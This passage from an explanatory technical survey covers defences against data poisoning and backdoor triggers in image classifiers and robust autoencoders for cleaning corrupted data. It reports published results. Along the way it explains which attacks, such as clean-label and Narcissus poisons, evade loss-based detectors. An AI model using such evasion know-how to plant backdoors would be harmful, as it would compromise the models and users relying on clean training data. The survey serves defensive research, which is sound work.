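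This explanation doesn't cover clean-label attacks, in which only the trigger sets the poisoned images apart from the rest of their class. Activation Clustering did worse on these attacks in Guo and colleagues' tests on digits. With about 19% of the class poisoned, its area under the curve was 0.75, compared with 0.997 for the same trigger with wrong labels.

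## Signals from loss, learning speed and influence

Outlier detectors inspect a network's representations after training. The training process also offers clues about which examples are poisoned, because a network learns some examples much sooner than others.

If a few hundred CIFAR-10 pictures are mislabelled at random, no rule connects the mistakes, so the network can only fit them by memorising each one. Their loss, the penalty for a wrong or unsure answer, stays high while the network learns rules that work for many pictures at once. Trimmed loss, which discards the examples that a model fits worst, relies on this.

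Now suppose that a few thousand pictures of trucks and frogs have the same white square and the label "deer". The rule "white square means deer" works for many pictures and is far simpler than any rule for recognising real deer. The network tends to learn it early, so these wrongly labelled pictures can reach a low loss before most of the correctly labelled ones.

### Anti-Backdoor Learning

In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks. In every case, the average loss fell faster on the poisoned examples than on the clean ones during the first few epochs (passes through the training data). For six of the attacks, the loss on the poisoned examples was almost zero after two epochs. Stronger attacks and higher poisoning rates made it fall faster.

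This seems to contradict Shen and Sanghavi, who removed a backdoor by stopping training early, while the marked pictures still had a high loss. Li and colleagues note that Shen and Sanghavi tested only a simple attack. The number of marked pictures may matter more, since Shen and Sanghavi used about 250 and Li and colleagues used 5,000.

Simply deleting the examples with the lowest loss after a few epochs doesn't work well. Some poisoned examples still have a high loss at that point, and several attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 poisons. By epoch 20, many clean examples have a low loss too. Li and colleagues therefore change the training procedure to keep the two groups apart:

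1. For the first 20 epochs, train with the loss sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ, where ℓ is an example's ordinary loss and γ = 0.5. Training lowers ℓ as usual while it is above 0.5, but pushes it back up once it drops below.
2. Set aside the 1% of examples with the lowest loss as suspected poisons.
3. Train on the whole dataset for another 60 epochs to recover accuracy.
4. For the last 20 epochs, raise the loss on the suspects while lowering it on everything else.

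A loss of 0.5 means that the network gives the labelled class a probability of about 61%. The trap in step 1 keeps the loss on clean examples from settling much below this level, but the loss on poisoned examples still falls below it because the network learns them much faster. On CIFAR-10, with a small patch as the trigger, 100% of the examples flagged as suspect were poisoned when the trap was used, compared with 26% when it was not. Picking examples at random would give 10%.

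This perfect precision is easier to achieve because the method only has to find 500 of the 5,000 poisons. Its true positive rate is therefore at most 10%. When Li and colleagues discarded the 500 suspects and retrained from scratch, the attack success rate was still 100%.

Step 4 makes better use of the 500 suspects. They have the same trigger as the 4,500 poisons still in the dataset, so training the network against the rule on the suspects weakens the rule for all the poisons. A small sample is enough because the network learned one simple rule that is repeated in every poison. The attack success rate fell to 3%.

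Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the method reduced the average attack success rate from 97.7% to 7.7%, and accuracy on normal images rose slightly. It also worked when 1% of the dataset was poisoned, and reasonably well when half was. The method always isolates 1% of the data, even when none of it is poisoned, but on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 this lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point.

### Attacks that weaken or reverse the signal

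The results were worst for an attack whose trigger combines ordinary image content. This attack still succeeded 30% of the time. Triggers tailored to each image succeeded 18% of the time on CIFAR-10. A faint pattern over the whole picture succeeded between 16% and 25% of the time, depending on the dataset. Li and colleagues suspect that such a pattern blends into the background and resembles features of clean pictures.

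Gao, Peng and colleagues, in *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* (2025), found more serious exceptions. For a backdoor that works only on inputs from one class, the losses of poisoned and clean examples overlapped, and loss was often higher for the poisoned ones. For Narcissus, a clean-label attack that poisoned just 25 CIFAR-10 images, the poisoned examples had a higher loss than the clean ones throughout training, so selecting the examples with the lowest loss would isolate clean images.

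### Learning features without labels

The meaning of a low loss also depends on how the network learned its features. Huang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, noticed that poisoned examples form their own cluster mainly because ordinary training learns features and labels together. Their defence separates the two:

1. Remove all the labels and train the network to give similar representations to differently altered copies of the same picture. The alterations, such as cropping, also damage many triggers.
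2. Freeze these representations, restore the labels, and train only the final layers, which turn a representation into a class.
3. Trust the half of the examples with the lowest loss. Remove the labels from the other half, and fine-tune the whole network on both halves.

After step 1, a truck with a white square lies among the other trucks, since nothing has linked the square to "deer". In step 2, its "deer" label therefore looks like an ordinary mistake, and its loss is high. The examples with the lowest loss are thus the most trustworthy here, whereas Anti-Backdoor Learning treats them as the most suspicious.

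With 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the defence reduced the success rates of three dirty-label attacks from 98% or more to below 2%. Accuracy on normal images fell by two to three percentage points. The defence also stopped a clean-label attack, although correctly labelled poisons have no obvious reason to show a high loss. The protection there presumably comes from the representations rather than from step 3.

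Other tests by Huang and colleagues support this explanation. When they learned the representations with labels and kept the rest of the procedure, the attacks succeeded at least 98% of the time. When they learned the representations without labels and stopped after step 2, the attacks succeeded only 5% to 7% of the time, but accuracy fell to about 82%. Step 3 mostly restores the lost accuracy.

Huang and colleagues' method is meant for safe training and would make a poor detector. If it marks half of the dataset as suspect and only 5% is poisoned, the false positive rate is at least 47%. They want the trusted half to contain as few poisoned examples as possible, and don't aim to separate the two groups accurately.

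### Telltale: the loss over time

Since poisoned examples can have either a high or a low loss, Gao and colleagues look at how each example's loss changes from epoch to epoch. Their method, Telltale, needs no clean reference set and works as follows:

1. Train a network normally and record the loss of every example after each epoch.
2. Keep only the epochs after training has levelled off. In one test, these were epochs 93 to 120.
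3. Compress each example's sequence of losses into a shorter one with a small neural network.
4. Apply a Fourier transform, which rewrites a sequence as a sum of waves and gives the strength and starting position of each.
5. Group the examples by density, as CCA-UD does, and flag those that lie apart from the main group.

Gao and colleagues discard the early epochs, whereas Anti-Backdoor Learning relies on them. They found that poisoned and clean examples differ more clearly late in training, when the loss fluctuates only a little. Using all the epochs reduced the share of poisons found from 99.9% to 90.2% for a patch trigger, and from 96% to 84% for the Narcissus attack.

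The Fourier transform is invertible, so it adds no information, but it changes which sequences count as close together. Without it, the method found only 83% of the patch poisons and wrongly flagged 40% of the clean images. Some of this drop in performance may come from the clustering settings, which would need adjusting if removing the transform changed the scale of the numbers.

| Data and attack | Poisoned examples flagged | Clean examples flagged |
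|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small patch | 99.9% | 0.17% |
| CIFAR-10, trigger tailored to each image | 97.2% | 0.23% |
| CIFAR-10, trigger that works on one class only | 97.4% | 0.31% |
| CIFAR-10, Narcissus | 96.0% | 0.61% |
| CIFAR-10, attack designed to mix the representations | 95.3% | 1.97% |
| CIFAR-10, no poison | – | 1.24% |
| Spoken digits | 94.7% | 0.27% |
| Film reviews | 99.4% | 0.17% |
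| Estimating age from photos | 100% | 0.04% |

These are excellent results for a method that uses no verified examples, but they don't quite support the abstract's claim that detection never fell below 95.52% and false positives never exceeded 0.61%. The last row, age estimation, is unusual because most detectors sort examples by class and this task has no classes. Telltale can handle it because it uses the loss, which every training task has.

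When poisons are rare, most of the flagged images can still be clean. For Narcissus, the method found about 24 of the 25 poisons but also flagged about 300 clean images, so only about 7% of its flags were right. It flagged about 620 images on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 and about 585, most of them poisoned, when the dataset contained 500 patch poisons. The number of flags is therefore almost useless for telling whether an attack took place, and someone has to look at the images.

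Many of Telltale's errors involve examples that the network got wrong. For an attack that slightly warps each image, Telltale missed 67 poisons, but the trained network didn't give the attacker's label to 40 of them, so the backdoor wasn't working on those images. Telltale also wrongly flagged 104 clean images, of which the network misclassified 61. Removing such images does little harm if they are just noisy, but some may be rare examples needed for training.

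### MeCa: resistance to perturbation

*Mellivora Capensis* (Pu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) starts from the idea that changing an image should affect a backdoored network's output less if the image is poisoned and its trigger stays intact. The network recognises a deer in a clean image from many details, and disturbing some of them can change its answer. In a poisoned image, the trigger alone can be enough to produce the answer "deer".

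Their method, MeCa, replaces a random patch of each image with noise chosen to raise the loss, and measures how much the network's predicted probabilities change. Poisoned images usually change less, but the two groups overlap too much for a simple threshold. MeCa therefore uses the measure only to pick out a few images that are almost certainly clean, and then amplifies the difference:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
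2. Find the images whose predictions change most, and raise the network's loss on them so that it unlearns how to classify clean images.
3. Train it further on the rest, where poisons now make up a larger share, and repeat step 2 with more images.
4. Treat every image that the final network misclassifies as clean, and train a new network on these images.

Anti-Backdoor Learning unlearns the backdoor and keeps the normal classifier. MeCa instead unlearns the normal classifier and keeps little besides the backdoor, which makes the network useless for classification but good at recognising poisoned images. The new network from step 4 can also relabel the poisoned images so that they become usable again.

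The table shows averages over five attacks with 5% of each dataset poisoned.

| Dataset | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, MeCa | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Anti-Backdoor Learning | Attack success, MeCa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.1% | 85.1% | 88.4% | 28.7% | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.6% | 59.0% | 88.4% | 19.2% | 0.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 38.8% | 37.9% | 98.8% | 55.7% | 0.0% |
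| Imagenette | 94.1% | 70.2% | 84.3% | 60.5% | 0.0% |

The loss of accuracy is not negligible on Imagenette, a set of about 9,500 larger photos in ten classes, although Pu and colleagues say it is. But all seven defences they compared with MeCa did even worse there, including one that had 2,000 clean images.

The comparison may also be unfair to Anti-Backdoor Learning. Pu and colleagues ran its unlearning step for five epochs instead of 20 and set the loss threshold to 0.8 instead of 0.5. Under their settings, an attack that adds a wave pattern to CIFAR-10 images still succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 0.09% for an attack of this type in Li and colleagues' tests.

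Pu and colleagues also prove that poisoned images resist perturbation, but only for an idealised model in which the number of poisons approaches the number of clean examples. At realistic poisoning rates, the evidence for MeCa is experimental.

### Groups that don't help each other

A loss describes one example at a time, but we can also examine how examples affect one another, for instance whether training on some pictures makes a network better at others. *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* (Jin, Sun and Rinard, 2021) defines this effect.

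Let S and T be two groups of examples. Train a network on a random share α of S and T combined, such as half, and measure its error on all of S. The average error over many such draws is ε(S | T; α). If T is empty, write it as ε(S; α). Then T is incompatible with S if

ε(S; α) ≤ ε(S | T; α),

that is, if adding T doesn't help the network with S.

Suppose a training set contains normal pictures of aeroplanes and birds, and someone adds pictures of aeroplanes with a patch and the label "bird". The added pictures don't help the network recognise normal aeroplanes and may make it misclassify some of them as birds. On CIFAR-10, Jin and colleagues found that accuracy on clean images fell as they added more poisoned pictures, mostly in the class those pictures came from.

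They also prove that incompatible groups can be separated. Suppose a dataset consists of clean and poisoned examples, and no part of either group helps with any part of the other. Then the smallest subset with the lowest possible error ε(S; α) is entirely clean or entirely poisoned, because adding examples from the other group can't reduce the error.

Checking every subset is impossible, so their algorithm, Inverse Self-Paced Learning, approximates the search:

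1. Train a network on a random part of the dataset.
2. Compute the loss of every example and keep the share with the lowest loss.
3. Train further on a random part of the examples kept, recompute all the losses, and keep a smaller share. Repeat until only a small group remains.
4. Set this group aside and start again with the rest of the data.
5. Train a separate network on each group. It votes for every group in which it predicts more than half of the labels correctly, and its vote counts in proportion to the size of its own group. Keep the groups that receive more than half of the total vote.

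This method also selects low-loss examples, but only to find examples that belong together. The first group it finds can be clean or poisoned, and a vote decides which groups to keep. The vote relies on most of the dataset being clean.

Jin and colleagues tested the method on 165 combinations of dataset, attack and poisoning rate. It succeeded in 134, meaning that the trigger changed a correct answer to the attacker's label less than 1% of the time. Accuracy on normal images fell from about 93% to 91% on CIFAR-10 and hardly changed on traffic signs.

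The method's success rate fell as more of the source class was poisoned, from 50 of 55 combinations at 5% to 36 of 55 at 20%. On CIFAR-10, it did worst against triggers that were small pictures, such as a copyright sign, stopping 12 of 24 attacks. It stopped 22 of 24 attacks that used a patch of at most nine pixels, while the best of Spectral Signatures, Activation Clustering and trimmed loss stopped 5.

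Clean-label attacks fit the definition of incompatible groups less clearly. Adding their poisons lowered overall accuracy on clean images but raised it for the class that contained them, since a model can still learn something about aeroplanes from a distorted aeroplane labelled "aeroplane". The poisoned and clean groups were incompatible only because the other classes lost more accuracy than this class gained.

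### Finding the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues use the same kind of relationship but assume only that poisoned examples strongly help each other. Their detector looks for the strongest feature, the one for which one more training example helps the most.

Someone who knew which pictures contained the trigger could measure its strength directly. But a detector has to find those pictures first, so it needs the strength of every possible group of examples at once.

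Khaddaj and colleagues get this from datamodels, an earlier technique for predicting the effect of changing a training set. They train many networks on random halves of the data and record each network's margin on every example z, meaning its score for z's label minus its highest score for any other class. They then fit weights so that, for a training subset S′,

margin on z ≈ sum of w(z, i) over all examples i in S′.

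The weight w(z, i) estimates how much including example i in training helps the network with example z. With n examples there are n² weights, or 2.5 billion for CIFAR-10.

These weights give the strength of a feature found in a group G of p examples. It is approximately the average, over all z in G, of

(average of w(z, i) over i in G) − (average of w(z, i) over i not in G).

The subtraction is needed because all the random subsets have the same size, so one more example from G means one fewer from outside it.

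Finding the strongest feature of size p then becomes a maximum-sum submatrix problem. The weights form an n × n table, and the goal is to choose p examples so that the entries where their rows and columns meet have the largest possible sum, after a correction for how much the whole dataset helps those p examples.

Suppose that each of ten poisoned pictures adds 0.2 to the margin of each of the other nine, and that all other weights are zero. A group of all ten contains 90 ordered pairs of poisoned pictures and scores 18 before the correction. A group of five poisoned and five clean pictures contains only 20 such pairs and scores 4. Poisons stand out because the score rises steeply as a group gets closer to the full set of them.

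Khaddaj and colleagues prove that the best group is exactly the set of poisoned examples if the trigger is sufficiently stronger than every other feature. How much stronger it must be depends on the number of poisoned examples and on how accurately the weights predict the margins.

In practice, nobody knows p, and finding the exact solution takes far too long. Even a simplified version kept a commercial solver busy for several days. The detector therefore uses a local search:

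1. Pick a group size k from ten values between 10 and 5,120, and start with a random group of k examples.
2. Swap one example in the group for one outside it, choosing the swap that improves the score most.
3. Repeat until no swap improves the score.
4. Run this search 1,000 times for each group size.
5. Give each example a score by counting how often it ended up in a final group, with each appearance counting 1/k.
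6. Remove the 10% of examples with the highest scores and retrain.

### Results in eight settings

Khaddaj and colleagues tested the detector in the same eight CIFAR-10 settings where they had checked their assumption. Each score in the table is the chance, in percent, that a random poisoned image ranks above a random clean one. The "Known group" scores come from the earlier check, which uses the true list of poisons, and the "Detector" scores come from the local search's ranking, which doesn't use that list.

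| Setting | Attack and poisoning rate | Score, known group | Score, detector | Accuracy before removal | Accuracy after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dirty-label, 1.5% | 99.9 | 94.3 | 86.6% | 85.1% |
| 2 | Dirty-label, 5% | 60.9 | 92.3* | 86.7% | 83.4% |
| 3 | Dirty-label, 1.5% | 98.0 | 74.4 | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| 4 | Dirty-label, 5% | 97.7 | 80.2 | 86.2% | 84.6% |
| 5 | Clean-label, 1.5% | 99.9 | 93.4 | 86.9% | 83.8% |
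| 6 | Clean-label, 5% | 99.9 | 93.2 | 87.1% | 84.9% |
| 7 | Clean-label, 5% | 97.0 | 91.1 | 87.0% | 84.2% |
| 8 | Clean-label, 10% | 98.3 | 95.5 | 86.9% | 84.8% |

*With networks trained on 30% of the data instead of 50%.

The detector's score is lower than the known group's score in nearly every setting, and much lower in settings 3 and 4. In those two settings, most of the gap seems to come from the search, since the weights contained a clear signal.

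Accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points, largely because the detector removes a fixed 10% of the data, or 20% in setting 2. At a poisoning rate of 1.5%, at most 750 of the 5,000 removed images are poisoned, so at least 85% are clean.

The next table compares attack success rates after removal and retraining. Khaddaj and colleagues gave no results for SPECTRE in settings 2 and 4.

| Setting | No defence | Activation Clustering | Spectral Signatures | SPECTRE | Inverse Self-Paced Learning | Khaddaj and colleagues |
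|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.9% | 88.3% | 73.8% | 87.7% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 96.4% | 96.3% | 95.4% | – | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 3 | 50.5% | 51.3% | 10.4% | 55.7% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 4 | 99.2% | 99.0% | 95.9% | – | 0.8% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 15.7% | 5.4% | 0.8% | 7.7% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| 6 | 58.6% | 45.4% | 0.7% | 46.8% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| 7 | 26.1% | 23.6% | 9.2% | 18.5% | 9.9% | 3.6% |
| 8 | 50.6% | 44.8% | 24.7% | 44.1% | 26.1% | 3.4% |

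The two methods based on how examples affect each other did far better overall than the three based on representations. SPECTRE did surprisingly badly, given that it nearly eliminated the backdoors in Hayase and colleagues' own tests. Those tests used a different network and different attacks, so this comparison doesn't settle how good SPECTRE is in general.

Inverse Self-Paced Learning was slightly better than the new detector in settings 1 to 6. It also reduced accuracy less, by about 0.6 percentage points on average compared with 2.3. The new detector was clearly better only in settings 7 and 8, which used a simpler clean-label attack. That attack adds the trigger without otherwise distorting the pictures, so the incompatibility assumption fails.

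That advantage requires a lot of computation. Each network took about 40 seconds to train, and training 100,000 of them took 16 graphics processors roughly a day per setting. This is feasible for small pictures and a small network, but not for a model that takes weeks to train, so influence methods for text need estimates that require less computation.

### When no single copy matters

The known group scored badly in setting 2 because random halves of the data already contained so many poisoned examples that adding one more made little difference.

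Suppose a dataset contains 2,500 poisoned pictures, and 1,000 are enough for a network to learn the backdoor fully. A random half of the data contains about 1,250 of them, and almost always between 1,180 and 1,320. All 100,000 networks trained on such halves therefore learn the backdoor fully, so they can't be used to measure what happens with fewer than 1,000 poisoned pictures.

In this example, training on 30% of the data reduces the typical number of copies to 750, and at that level each additional picture still makes a difference. That is why the signal returned when Khaddaj and colleagues used smaller subsets in setting 2.

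The right subset size depends on the trigger as well as the poisoning rate. Setting 4 had the same rate as setting 2 and an even more successful attack, but random halves worked well there, perhaps because the network needed more copies to learn that trigger. Someone cleaning real data would have to try several subset sizes, and each one would require training another 100,000 networks.

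## Autoencoders that clean data without labels

Most of the methods in the last section need class labels to train a classifier, and they flag examples without repairing them. An autoencoder needs no labels, so it also works on unlabelled sensor logs and tables. It can also estimate what a corrupted example looked like before the damage.

An autoencoder consists of two networks. The encoder E turns an input x into a short list of numbers called the code, and the decoder D rebuilds x from the code. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖x − D(E(x))‖² over the whole dataset. The code must be short because the network could copy its input through a long enough one. A short code only has room for structure that many examples share, so the decoder rebuilds unusual details badly or replaces them with something typical.

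Suppose ten thermometers hang in one room, each row of a table contains their readings at one moment, and an autoencoder compresses each row to a single number. The readings are nearly equal, so the best number to keep is their average, which the decoder outputs ten times. If one thermometer reads 10 degrees too high in one row, the average rises by 1 degree. The faulty reading is then 9 degrees from its reconstruction, while the others are only about 1 degree from theirs, so the fault is easy to spot. Replacing the faulty reading with its reconstruction reduces its error from 10 degrees to about 1.

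The last degree of error remains because the encoder included the faulty reading in its average. Faulty readings don't always produce a high reconstruction error. If all ten thermometers read 1,000 degrees, the average is 1,000 and the reconstruction is perfect. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) proves that every linear autoencoder perfectly reconstructs some points arbitrarily far from its training data. It also reports the same behaviour in nonlinear networks, even when the training data was entirely clean.

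### The variational autoencoder

Several of the methods below build on the variational autoencoder, which Kingma and Welling (2013) introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*. Its encoder outputs a probability distribution over codes, q(z|x), usually a bell curve with its own mean and spread for each number in the code. Its decoder turns a code z into a distribution over inputs, p(x|z). There is also a fixed distribution p(z), called the prior, which is usually a standard bell curve. Training maximises

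E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)),

where the average E is over codes drawn from q(z|x). The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. If the decoder outputs bell curves with a fixed spread σ, this term is the squared reconstruction error times −1/(2σ²), plus a constant.

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the code's distribution for this input differs from the prior. It is zero if the encoder ignores the input. A code number with mean μ and spread s adds ½(μ² + s² − 1 − ln s²) to this term, so a mean of 2 with a spread of 0.1 adds 3.8.

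We can also read the negative of the objective as the length of a message, so training a variational autoencoder amounts to looking for the shortest description of the data. *Tutorial on Variational Autoencoders* (2016) describes a sender who transmits the code first and then the extra information the receiver needs to recover x exactly. The divergence is the length of the first part, and −log p(x|z) is the length of the second. With natural logarithms, both are measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. *Practical Lossless Compression with Latent Variables using Bits Back Coding* (2019) describes a compression scheme whose expected message length equals the negative of the objective.

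### Splitting the data into two parts

If the encoder and decoder are linear, the best autoencoder is principal component analysis (PCA), which summarises a table by the few directions in which it varies most. One wildly wrong entry can throw PCA off completely. Candès, Li and colleagues (2009), in *Robust Principal Component Analysis?*, instead split the table M into two parts:

minimise ‖L‖\* + λ‖S‖₁, subject to L + S = M.

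The norm ‖L‖\* is the sum of L's singular values, which is small if a few patterns can generate all of L. The norm ‖S‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in S, which is small if most entries are zero. For surveillance video, L contains the fixed background and S contains the people walking past.

Candès and colleagues prove that, for an n × n table, setting λ = 1/√n recovers both L and the errors S exactly with high probability. The errors can be arbitrarily large and affect a constant fraction of the entries. The proof requires that L is simple enough, that its patterns are spread over many entries, and that the errors are in random positions. They point out that separation can be impossible if the errors fill a few columns, because S then has a simple structure too.

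A watermark has this kind of structure. Suppose the table has 10,000 images as rows and fewer than 10,000 pixels as columns, which makes λ = 1/100. A watermark adds the same amount a to the same 100 pixels in m of the images. Putting it in S adds λ · 100m · a = ma to the total penalty, while putting it in L adds at most a√(100m) = 10a√m. With 25 watermarked images, the penalty is lower for S (25a compared with 50a), but with 400 it is lower for L (200a compared with 400a). The two penalties are equal at 100 images, so once the watermark is on more than 1% of the images, the correct split no longer has the lowest penalty.

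Zhou and Paffenroth (2017), in *Anomaly Detection with Robust Deep Autoencoders*, replace the linear part with an autoencoder. They minimise ‖L − D(E(L))‖ + λ‖S‖₁, again with L + S equal to the data, by repeating three steps:

1. Subtract the current S from the data, and train the autoencoder on the remainder.
2. Rebuild the remainder, and subtract the result from the original data.
3. Move every entry of this difference towards zero by λ, and set entries smaller than λ to zero. The result is the new S.

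They tested this on 784-pixel images of handwritten digits by flipping randomly chosen pixels between dark and light, then training a classifier on each autoencoder's codes. With 80 to 300 damaged pixels per image, the classifier's error rate was up to 30% higher with the ordinary autoencoder's codes than with the robust one's. The two autoencoders did equally well with fewer than about 50 damaged pixels and equally badly with more than 300.

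In another test, they hid 265 pictures of other digits among 4,859 pictures of the digit 4. They used a version of the penalty that treats each image as a group, so that S contains whole images. The autoencoder reached an F1 score, which combines precision and the true positive rate, of 0.64. Isolation forest, a standard method that looks for points that a few random cuts separate from the rest, scored 0.37.

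Choosing λ required labels, however. The method flags every image if λ is too small and none if it is too large. Zhou and Paffenroth picked the value with the best F1 score, which they calculated using the labels. They did the same for isolation forest, so the comparison is fair, but someone with unlabelled data couldn't choose λ this way.

They also proposed grouping the penalty by pixel to catch a camera pixel that is always on, but didn't test this. It may not work, because a decoder can easily rebuild a constant, leaving no reconstruction error to move into S.

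### Giving suspicious data less weight

Akrami, Joshi and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Variational Autoencoder*, keep the data whole and change the loss instead. Ordinary training penalises squared error without limit, so a few badly rebuilt outliers can have a large influence. They replace this part of the objective with one based on the β-divergence, a measure from robust statistics. For a decoder that outputs bell curves, each example's influence on training is then multiplied by a factor proportional to

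exp(−β‖x − x̂‖² / (2σ²)),

where x̂ is the reconstruction. With σ = 1 and β = 0.01, this is 0.78 for a squared error of 50 and 0.08 for a squared error of 500. As β approaches zero, the method becomes an ordinary variational autoencoder.

When 10% of the images in a set of digits were pure noise, the ordinary autoencoder learned to reproduce the noise, while the robust one turned noise images into digits. Akrami and colleagues also damaged 10% of a set of brain scans with dark bands or bright spots at random places. The chance that a damaged pixel had a higher reconstruction error than an undamaged one was 0.85 for the robust version and 0.20 for the ordinary one, so the ordinary one usually rebuilt damaged pixels better than undamaged ones. This is encouraging for structured errors, since the bands and spots resemble one another, but their positions varied at random.

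One way to choose β without labels is to feed the trained network images of pure noise and compare its output with new images generated by the decoder. On clothing pictures, the two looked different at β = 0.0003 and indistinguishable at 0.0007. At 0.0009, the network gave the same output for every input. This check works for outliers that look like noise, but it may not work for watermarked photos, which look mostly like normal ones.

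*Robust Variational Autoencoder for Tabular Data with Beta Divergence* (2020) extends the method to tables with categorical data. The extended version was more accurate than a standard variational autoencoder on network traffic records.

### A probability for every cell

Giving a whole example less weight is wasteful if only one of its values is wrong. Eduardo, Nazábal and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Variational Autoencoders for Outlier Detection and Repair of Mixed-Type Data*, therefore estimate for each cell of a table the probability π that it is clean. In the objective, they replace the cell's term log p(x|z) with

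π log p(x|z) + (1 − π) log p₀(x),

and add a penalty that keeps π close to a prior guess α. Here p₀ is a deliberately vague model of errors, which is a broad bell curve for numbers and gives every category the same probability. A cell's influence on the decoder is proportional to π, so suspicious cells hardly affect it.

The best π has an exact formula:

π = sigmoid(E[log(p(x|z)/p₀(x))] + log(α/(1 − α))), where sigmoid(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

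Suppose a column has ten categories, so p₀ = 0.1, and α is 0.95, the value used in the tests. If the decoder gives the recorded category a probability of 0.5, the cell has a 99% chance of being clean, but if it gives 0.001, that chance falls to 16%.

The same probabilities give a score for a whole row, which is the sum of −log π over its cells. Adding up the ordinary likelihoods works less well in tables that mix numbers and categories, because probability densities and category probabilities are on different scales, and the numbers often dominate the sum.

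The main tests used four public tables with 6,497 to 32,561 rows, on wine, personal income, credit defaults and printed letters. The researchers corrupted between 1% and 50% of the rows and changed a random fifth of the cells in each of those rows, so between 0.2% and 10% of all cells were wrong. In the main setting, they changed numbers by adding Gaussian noise with five times the column's standard deviation, and replaced categories with others chosen at random. They also tried Laplace noise, log-normal noise, a mixture of two Gaussians, and category errors that favoured common categories.

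On average, the model found corrupted cells about as well as a set of separate networks that each predict one column from the others, and better than the remaining methods. The differences in detection were not clearly significant, with average p-values of 0.07 against a tuned variational autoencoder and 0.12 against the separate networks. The model also made the best repairs on average at every corruption level, with the largest advantage when little of the data was corrupt, although its repairs to categorical values were slightly worse. The researchers tuned the other methods' settings on a tenth of each table in which they knew which cells were wrong, but the model didn't need this labelled data.

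A further test used ten datasets in which the outliers were whole rows from a different class. The new model ranked an outlier above a normal row with an average probability of 0.85, compared with 0.80 for an earlier method called ABDA, and it did better than ABDA on seven of the ten datasets.

Identifying suspect cells also helps reduce the leftover error in the thermometer example. In one variant, the model first estimates π, then replaces the cells it flags as dirty with average values and rebuilds them from the remaining cells. This improved repairs, particularly when few cells were corrupt.

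All the added noise in the main tests was random, so the results say little about a fault that repeats.

### Why repetition defeats these methods

All these robust methods assume that the network reconstructs corrupted data badly. If the network learns to reconstruct a repeated error, S becomes empty, the β-divergence gives the corrupted examples full weight, and π rises towards 1.

The message-length view explains why the network learns such errors. In a hypothetical example, damage changes 28 of an image's 784 pixels by 0.5 each, and the decoder's spread σ is 0.5. Leaving the damage out of the reconstruction adds 0.5²/(2 × 0.5²) = 0.5 nats per damaged pixel to the message length, or 14 nats in total. The code could instead record the damage so that the decoder can reproduce it.

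| Type of damage | Cost of recording it | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| One of eight fixed patterns, equally likely | ln 8 ≈ 2.1 nats | 14 nats |
| Always the same 28 pixels, each randomly lighter or darker | 28 · ln 2 ≈ 19 nats | 14 nats |
| 28 random pixels, each randomly lighter or darker | about 138 nats | 14 nats |

Recording a fixed pattern saves almost seven times as many nats as it uses, while recording random damage uses more than it saves. The code must also record whether each image is damaged. If 10% of the images are, this adds about 3.3 nats per damaged image, including the small amount added for the clean ones, so learning the patterns still shortens the message overall. *Variational Lossy Autoencoder* (2016) gives the general rule that a variational autoencoder uses its code when that shortens the whole message.

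The decoder also has to store the eight patterns in its weights, but the objective has no penalty for this, and all the damaged images share them.

The comparison depends on σ. With σ = 0.1, the saving rises to 350 nats, and recording even random damage would save more nats than it uses if the code had room for it. Only the code's limited size can then keep random damage out, but the code can easily fit a choice between eight patterns.

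A backdoor trigger is also a fixed pattern. A 3 × 3 patch changes 27 of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image. Under the same assumptions as in the table, reproducing the patch saves 13.5 nats. If 1% of the images have the patch, recording its presence takes about 5.6 nats per poisoned image, so learning it gives a net saving.

Even if the network didn't learn the patch, the patch would be hard to detect from an image's total error. If each colour value has an independent error with spread σ, the total varies between clean images with a standard deviation of √(3,072/2) ≈ 39 nats. Repairing the images could still help, because a truck labelled "deer" that has lost its patch remains mislabelled but no longer contributes to the backdoor.

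### The regularisation dilemma

Regularisation can try to prevent the network from learning the error by restricting it further, for example with shorter codes or penalties on large weights. The network still reproduces the error if the regularisation is too weak, but if it is too strong, the network also loses clean detail and rebuilds every input as something close to the average, such as a blurry shirt without its print.

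There may be no code length in between that removes a fault and keeps the real variation. Suppose thermometer 7 reads 10 degrees too high in 5% of the rows. Suppose also that five of the ten thermometers hang near a window, and the temperature difference between them and the other five varies with a standard deviation of 1 degree. Leaving the fault out of the code adds about 4.3 to the average squared error of a row, while leaving out the window's effect adds only 2.5. A two-number code will therefore record the room's temperature and, beyond that, mostly the fault. A one-number code loses both the fault and the window's effect, and a three-number code keeps both.

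Even for random errors, the right amount of regularisation depends on the data. In tests on four tables, the best weight penalty for the ordinary variational autoencoder was 0.1 for letters, 1 for incomes, and 10 for both wines and credit defaults. Eduardo and colleagues found these values using cells they knew to be corrupt.

Another way to restrict an autoencoder is to stop its training very early. In *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues (2026) train one for only ten rounds. After each round, they measure how closely each example's reconstruction matches the original in direction. To measure how erratically this similarity changes, they take the standard deviation of its round-to-round changes. They then use an isolation forest to remove examples with unusual values.

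They tested the method on ten datasets, including network attacks, card fraud and heartbeats, and trained eight kinds of anomaly detector on the cleaned data. The detectors' F1 scores improved by 11.2% on average, and the cleaning kept at least 90% of the normal examples. The user doesn't need to know how much of the data is corrupt, although isolation forest still relies on its own estimate.

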